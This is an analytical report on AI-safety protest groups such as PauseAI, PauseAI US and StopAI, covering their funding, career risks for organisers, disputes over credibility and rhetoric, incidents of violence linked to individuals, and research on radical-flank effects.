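In a survey reported by 80,000 Hours, AI safety leaders rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours also warns that there are few jobs, that people without relevant experience may struggle to get one, and that organisations sometimes struggle to find great candidates. Jobs and great candidates could both be scarce if the groups have plenty of willing people but too little money for new posts and too few applicants who know how a legislature works.

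The survey is also weak evidence that protest groups in particular need more staff, because advocacy includes lobbying, litigation and drafting bills. The seven organisations the review lists as worth considering mostly do that kind of work, and PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI aren't among them.

Getting a paid post can take years, even for someone with a strong background. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Fournes was a machine learning engineer who took a sabbatical and joined in November 2023. He then worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly building up the French chapter, before becoming chief executive. His ten-year career, which included quantitative finance, probably made the unpaid work easier to afford. Volunteering doesn't guarantee a paid post, since PauseAI looked for experienced movement builders when it hired its current staff.

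### Money and places

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. It now needs $300,000 a year just to survive, because it has an executive team to pay. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes set out what larger budgets would buy:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two PauseCons a year |
| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organisers, and money for new chapters |
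| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two, senior public affairs staff, a content team, a chief of staff and paid campaigns |

More than tripling the survival budget would therefore create about five jobs. About 2,400 people a year were applying to volunteer. Most weren't looking for work, but if one in twenty were, there would be 120 candidates for those five jobs. The PauseAI federation as a whole was also getting new volunteers faster than it could take them in, though some chapters had room.

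The existing jobs aren't secure. PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. Fournes then told a commenter that a large donation should keep it going for another two months, until December, and that volunteers would run it again if necessary. It is unclear whether PauseAI has raised enough since then. The London march in November doesn't show whether it has, because the British chapter now has to raise its own money. PauseAI Australia says its volunteers would carry on without the central body, so the movement could well continue even if the paid jobs end.

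PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global agreed to fund it only until the end of June. By July, the chapter had raised around £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, roughly a fifth less than it needs. It had enough money left for about three months at its lowest level of spending, and nobody had yet offered anything through its appeal on Manifund, a site where people fund projects directly. The £100,000 has to cover a director, a deputy director and all other costs, so employing the two must cost less than £50,000 each on average.

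Support for volunteers is much smaller. In December 2025, PauseAI was raising €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month through 2026. It said the money could help someone with a few spare hours at weekends become a chapter leader. That might be true in Kenya or Nigeria, where PauseAI has organisers and living costs are lower, but in London or Paris €175 a month would barely cover travel and lunches. PauseAI also gives one-off grants, usually under €2,000, for projects such as an event, a video or a survey. Volunteers can use these to try running a project without leaving their jobs.

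### Who pays

Much of the money comes from individual donors. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff and is the first chapter to support itself. PauseAI US has had at least one large institutional grant. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists $200,000 for raising public awareness and building community engagement. Split among three employees, that would pay each about $67,000 for one year and leave nothing for travel or events.

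In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore argued that small donations matter more to political organisations because many common sources of charitable funding exclude them. Not every funder excludes them, as the Future of Life Institute's grant shows. American law lets charities do limited lobbying, so some of the exclusion probably comes from funders' own policies, which they could change.

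Far more money is going into elections. Public First Action, a non-profit with several political action committees, supports safeguards on AI and says it has raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of this had arrived in the previous ten days. That $20 million is more than thirty times what PauseAI spent in three years. Anthropic had earlier given the group another $20 million. PauseAI US is unlikely to get money from Anthropic, since its staff tell people that working at an AI company is wrong. One prospective donor saw this as a reason to give to PauseAI US, because Anthropic money was unlikely to make a smaller donation pointless.

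The surge of public interest in September doesn't seem to have solved the funding problem. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published on 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote that grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety community. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and was appealing for donations, so this isn't a neutral assessment. Gates also wrote that groups that are always short of money can become too cautious to act when they get the chance.

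### Before leaving a job

A newcomer should first work out how many months they could live without a salary. Someone with €20,000 in savings who spends €1,800 a month could last about 11 months, or about 12 with PauseAI's stipend. Fournes worked unpaid for two years, which would cost more than €43,000 at the same rate. Anyone offered a paid post should ask how many months of wages the group has in the bank, and what happens to the job if the next grant doesn't arrive.

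The legal risk depends largely on the group. PauseAI and PauseAI US keep their protests lawful, while StopAI's blockades have led to arrests and a jail sentence. A conviction could also make it harder to work in government, which 80,000 Hours considers the most valuable experience for advocacy. Government employers are likely to look through applicants' social media, even if they have only campaigned lawfully. Anyone living abroad on a visa would be wise to get legal advice before risking arrest.

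Experience managing volunteers, running events and dealing with journalists would be useful in other campaigns, public relations or politics. Technical skills are easier to lose, because a programmer or researcher who leaves AI for two years will return to a very different field. 80,000 Hours says it is usually easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way, so someone who could get a job with a legislator might do that first and volunteer later.

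Many tasks don't require leaving a job. Wiblin first advises people who can't switch careers to tell friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, which might lead one of those listeners to take a full-time role. Joseph Miller has been working on a doctorate at Oxford while directing PauseAI UK, and the IT worker whose first meeting in Australia went so badly still has a day job.

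## Whether protest damages credibility, relations with AI companies and policy influence

Someone who gives up a salary to organise protests mostly risks their own money, but critics within the AI safety community think protesters also put other people's work at risk, because politicians and journalists are unlikely to tell the various groups apart. They worry that protest makes everyone who fears AI look unserious, alienates sympathetic people inside the companies, and exhausts the patience of officials whom policy groups rely on.

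### Chants and slogans

Marcus Abramovitch wrote in a November 2024 forum thread, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" reflected badly on effective altruism and AI safety. He complained that protesters were screaming that people were evil when they could have been drafting legislation or training researchers.

When others asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to the first video he had found of a PauseAI protest. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody from PauseAI in the video called Sam Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei evil, and Abramovitch agreed that he might have misremembered. The crowd had chanted that several AI companies "suck" and that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were reckless. Abramovitch still thought the chants would look ridiculous to people who knew little about the subject. Ben West replied that "reckless" was mild for a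 protest, and that such chants were perfectly compatible with a movement winning an international pause.

West is right that the chant was mild, and it at least criticised the two men's behaviour. But neither West nor Abramovitch had any evidence about what passers-by thought.

Another critic in the thread, Matrice Jacobine, said PauseAI was copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it, and likened this to Extinction Rebellion protesting in the mid-19th century. Greg Colbourn thought the late 1980s were a closer match, around the time the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Elmore asked how people think such a consensus forms, and said part of the work is resisting industry attempts to confuse the issue. Jacobine's comparison looks weaker now that senior staff at AI companies publicly put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more.

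Jacobine's other argument has held up better. If protesters predict imminent catastrophe and it doesn't come, people may ignore later warnings, including correct ones. Colbourn said he would happily accept that loss of credibility, but much of the damage would be to other people's credibility. Organisers can reduce the risk by saying that nobody knows how to make these systems safe, which stays true whether or not disaster arrives by a particular date.

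Some well-known researchers already seem to think that being seen with protesters would hurt them. Fournes says people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. He gave this as one reason PauseAI attracts few famous signatories, along with its small budget and network.

### The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

A protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024 led to a dispute about accuracy. PauseAI US had planned a general demonstration. Then OpenAI changed its usage policy, which had banned military uses, and news emerged of its work with the Pentagon. Elmore kept the usual demand for a pause and added a "small ask", that OpenAI reverse the policy change.

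Holly Elmore's press release said OpenAI had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. The mistake made the accusation much more serious, because the charter states the company's guiding principles, while the usage policy sets rules for customers. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a forum thread she began in 2022, Elmore said she had mixed up the words and her proofreaders had missed it. She spent hours tracking down copies, marked the corrections and told the protesters' group chat.

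Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought the corrected version was still misleading. Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, wrote that OpenAI was only working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. The press release mentioned none of this, and he said many protesters didn't know it. Samin wanted the effective altruism community to find a way to prevent such unilateral decisions. Elmore answered that PauseAI US wasn't an effective altruism organisation and didn't need that community's approval.

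Samin accepted that the word "charter" was an honest mistake. His complaint about what the press release left out is stronger, because someone who reads that a company has dropped a rule so it could work with the Pentagon will probably picture weapons, and one more sentence would have prevented that. OpenAI later took on openly military work, including a partnership with the defence company Anduril that it announced in December 2024, but the press release needed to be accurate when Elmore sent it.

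The small demand also had a drawback. One critic noted that people who came to support a pause were also adding to the turnout for a complaint about military contracts, which many of them might not share.

### Association with violence

In November 2025 StopAI announced that its co-founder Sam Kirchner had assaulted another member, whom Goldman identifies as Matthew Hall. StopAI said the victim had refused to give Kirchner access to the group's money. It also said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

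StopAI expelled Kirchner and told the police. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty, and the group warned the major AI companies, though it said at the time that it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside that day. No court has tested StopAI's account.

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman reported that the accused was Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. He had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, but anyone can join it, so his posts don't show that PauseAI directed or encouraged him.

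In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI called attacks on Altman and his home morally wrong and contrary to its aims. PauseAI US stressed that it was a separate organisation, and StopAI said it had already removed both its founders.

StopAI's warning about Kirchner probably damaged its own reputation, but silence could have put people in danger. It is harder to tell whether talk of extinction makes violence more likely. Someone who believes a few engineers are about to kill everyone might decide that peaceful protest isn't enough. Two alleged cases can't show how common that reaction is, and people can also learn about extinction risk from books and newspapers rather than from activists. Activist groups can still decide how their own members talk about those engineers.

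### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI made that decision publicly around the end of August 2026, when Fournes emailed supporters that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Fournes wrote that PauseAI would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Fournes also argued that a movement wouldn't win by vilifying people it needed to bring into negotiations.

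Elmore thinks that people easily ignore polite criticism and that an angry confrontation can start to change someone's mind. In June 2025 she wrote that "it should hurt to work with AI companies", and that people should look for excuses not to. She accused effective altruists of caring more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happens to the world. She has since said that it is wrong to work for the companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. She has also said that calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

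Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed with the gist of her complaint about courage. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that this could kill everyone, and that he had struggled with the pressure himself. Chris Leong agreed that many people lacked courage, but thought shouting at them would mostly cause strife unless someone also showed them a realistic alternative.

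By then Elmore had decided that trying to persuade effective altruists was no longer worth her energy. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she described reaching this decision after a donation contest in which she spent a lot of time answering their questions and ranked well, but did not win the prize money.

Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, had complained about Elmore before the break. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, he said he had repeatedly asked both organisations to oppose her personal attacks on him and others, and that they had refused. He has said that she compared him to a defender of slavery. She had objected to a post that seemed friendly to AI companies. Kasten says the post was a joke, but at least one other reader also took it seriously. He said he would give nothing to PauseAI US while Elmore was there, or to PauseAI while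 it had the same name and didn't properly explain how closely the two had once been linked.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the reasons PauseAI gave for the break. He thought it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. He also thought reluctance to judge character was part of why the AI safety community had lost its independence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he would be frantic to cut ties with PauseAI US if he were in PauseAI's position, but he didn't endorse all of PauseAI's reasoning.

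Ngo is right that a campaign needs to talk about whether people keep their promises. One commenter suggested that an organisation could say that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and that he returned as chief executive, but leave individual members to say whether they trust him. Everyone can check those facts, but if the organisation said whether it trusted Altman, it would commit thousands of supporters to one person's opinion.

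The argument became more heated over Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" for AI company employees, including those who work on safety. Critics said the phrase suggested punishing people under laws that didn't exist when they acted, and they thought it unwise to leave opponents no way to back down. One defender replied that a trial is society's alternative to violence, and that most people would want to prosecute anyone who recklessly built a doomsday machine. But he would have called instead for prosecution under existing law and new laws for the future, which makes the same moral point without comparing anyone to the Nazis.

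Elmore's approach attracts some people and repels others. One supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because he assumed PauseAI endorsed her. Another person read her posts while deciding where to donate and liked a lot of what he found. In *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, the podcaster Liron Shapira credits her with widening the range of acceptable opinion but disagrees with her habit of psychoanalysing the people she criticises. Nobody seems to have counted how many people she has won over or put off.

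### What company employees are asking for

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement seeking help to build a plan for slowing down. This gives PauseAI a good reason to keep talking to them. A safety researcher at one of these companies could write a paper about the dangers of AI, which PauseAI could then show to politicians, but she is less likely to help people who want to put her on trial.

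Elmore could reply that the signatories were still working for the companies, and that public criticism may have made them uncomfortable enough to sign. The number of signatures doesn't show why people signed. It does show that company employees aren't all hostile, which is a problem for any tactic that treats them as if they were. PauseAI US could still campaign against the companies' leaders while offering employees a way to leave or speak out.

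### Access to politicians

80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting can lose other groups their access too. After a frustrating meeting with one campaigner, an aide may turn down the next request that mentions extinction, and the group that made it may never learn why.

80,000 Hours worries about awkward meetings like the Australian volunteer's first one. But the aide there said no constituent had ever raised AI, so other groups probably had little access that the meeting could damage. The chapter has also kept getting meetings. The risk is likely greater in Washington, where policy groups already have relationships with the same few offices.

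PauseAI doesn't seem to have lost access to policymakers by protesting, since the Westminster Hall debate and the conference at the European Parliament both came after it had held protests. Other organisations might have lost meetings because of the protests, but nobody has documented a case.

Caution can also limit influence, because an adviser who keeps access by leaving out the main danger gains little from it. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who sometimes works with AI companies, commented on Elmore's thread that the policy professionals he meets are terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. He argued that someone who never expresses an opinion on the way to the top will find that nobody listens once they get there.

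Advocates can also waste their access by asking for the wrong thing. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, said in an interview that he didn't sign the 2023 pause letter partly because its political downsides were large relative to its benefit. He preferred to help governments supervise the companies, and thought a pause would do more good later, when the danger was greater. He added that he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore says he has since told her that he was criticising unilateral pauses, which PauseAI doesn't seek. His argument about timing also gets weaker as AI becomes more capable.

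Abramovitch would rather campaign for measures such as registering advanced chips and making companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Colbourn replied that those rules achieve little unless someone can stop a company when its model fails a test. A law could require both the tests and a halt after a failed one.

Some critics of protest don't want a pause. Matthew Barnett expects AI to bring large benefits, so he would reject a five-year delay that reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points. If the delay reduced the risk by ten percentage points, he might campaign for it. Better protest tactics wouldn't change his mind, so an organiser who receives advice about tactics should first find out whether the adviser wants the campaign to succeed.

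### Experiments on extreme tactics

Research on other movements can test some of these claims. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people learned about protests that used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. People considered the actions immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters.

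Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then studied how one group's tactics affect support for another group. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. The moderate group's description stayed the same, while the other group's aims and tactics varied. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

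That last result counts against Elmore's hope that demanding an indefinite pause would make milder policies look moderate. But her argument was about which laws politicians would consider, while the experiments measured support for organisations.

A real campaign seems to have had a similar effect to the one in the experiments. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, so other news could have contributed.

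AI protests differ from the protests in these studies. StopAI's blockades are closer to the tactics studied than anything PauseAI does, but locking an office door inconveniences far fewer people than blocking a motorway. None of the studies tested a march, a chant about recklessness or the moral condemnation of company employees. The studies also measured the general public's opinion, whereas much of the criticism of AI protest concerns its effect on officials and researchers.

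The public also has to be able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was already famous, and its name is hard to confuse with Just Stop Oil's. Many people have never heard of PauseAI, PauseAI US or StopAI, and the first two names are nearly identical. If StopAI blocks a road, some people may prefer PauseAI, while others may decide that AI protesters are a nuisance.

### Choosing words, targets and allies

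An organiser writing a press release should ask someone outside the group what they think it means. In 2024, proofreaders who knew the story failed to catch the mistaken word "charter", and an outsider could also have pointed out that the corrected version suggested weapons. A placard that names a specific broken promise gives passers-by something to look up, unlike one that says "OpenAI sucks".

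Demonstrating outside a company's headquarters mostly inconveniences the company. Blocking traffic inconveniences commuters instead, and people in the experiments reacted badly to it. Naming an executive who made a safety commitment is also fairer than targeting a junior researcher who may have signed the July statement.

PauseAI's approach to allies comes from Bill Moyer, a strategist who argued that successful movements need people in different roles, including rebels who force an issue onto the agenda and organisers who win over the majority. Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the organisers. They accept that radical activists can be useful, but won't form alliances with groups they expect to foster violence or undermine PauseAI's long-term aims. The experiments give some support to this approach, since a moderate group can benefit from radicals without cooperating with them.

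A group should decide in advance what would make it disown an ally or expel a member. Threats of violence require immediate action, including warning anyone in danger, as StopAI did in Kirchner's case. Disagreements about tone leave more time to talk privately first. If they end in a public break, a statement will reach only some of the people who confuse the two groups. Another commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* thought only a name change would separate the reputations of PauseAI and PauseAI US, but in November PauseAI's British chapter was still marching under the old name.
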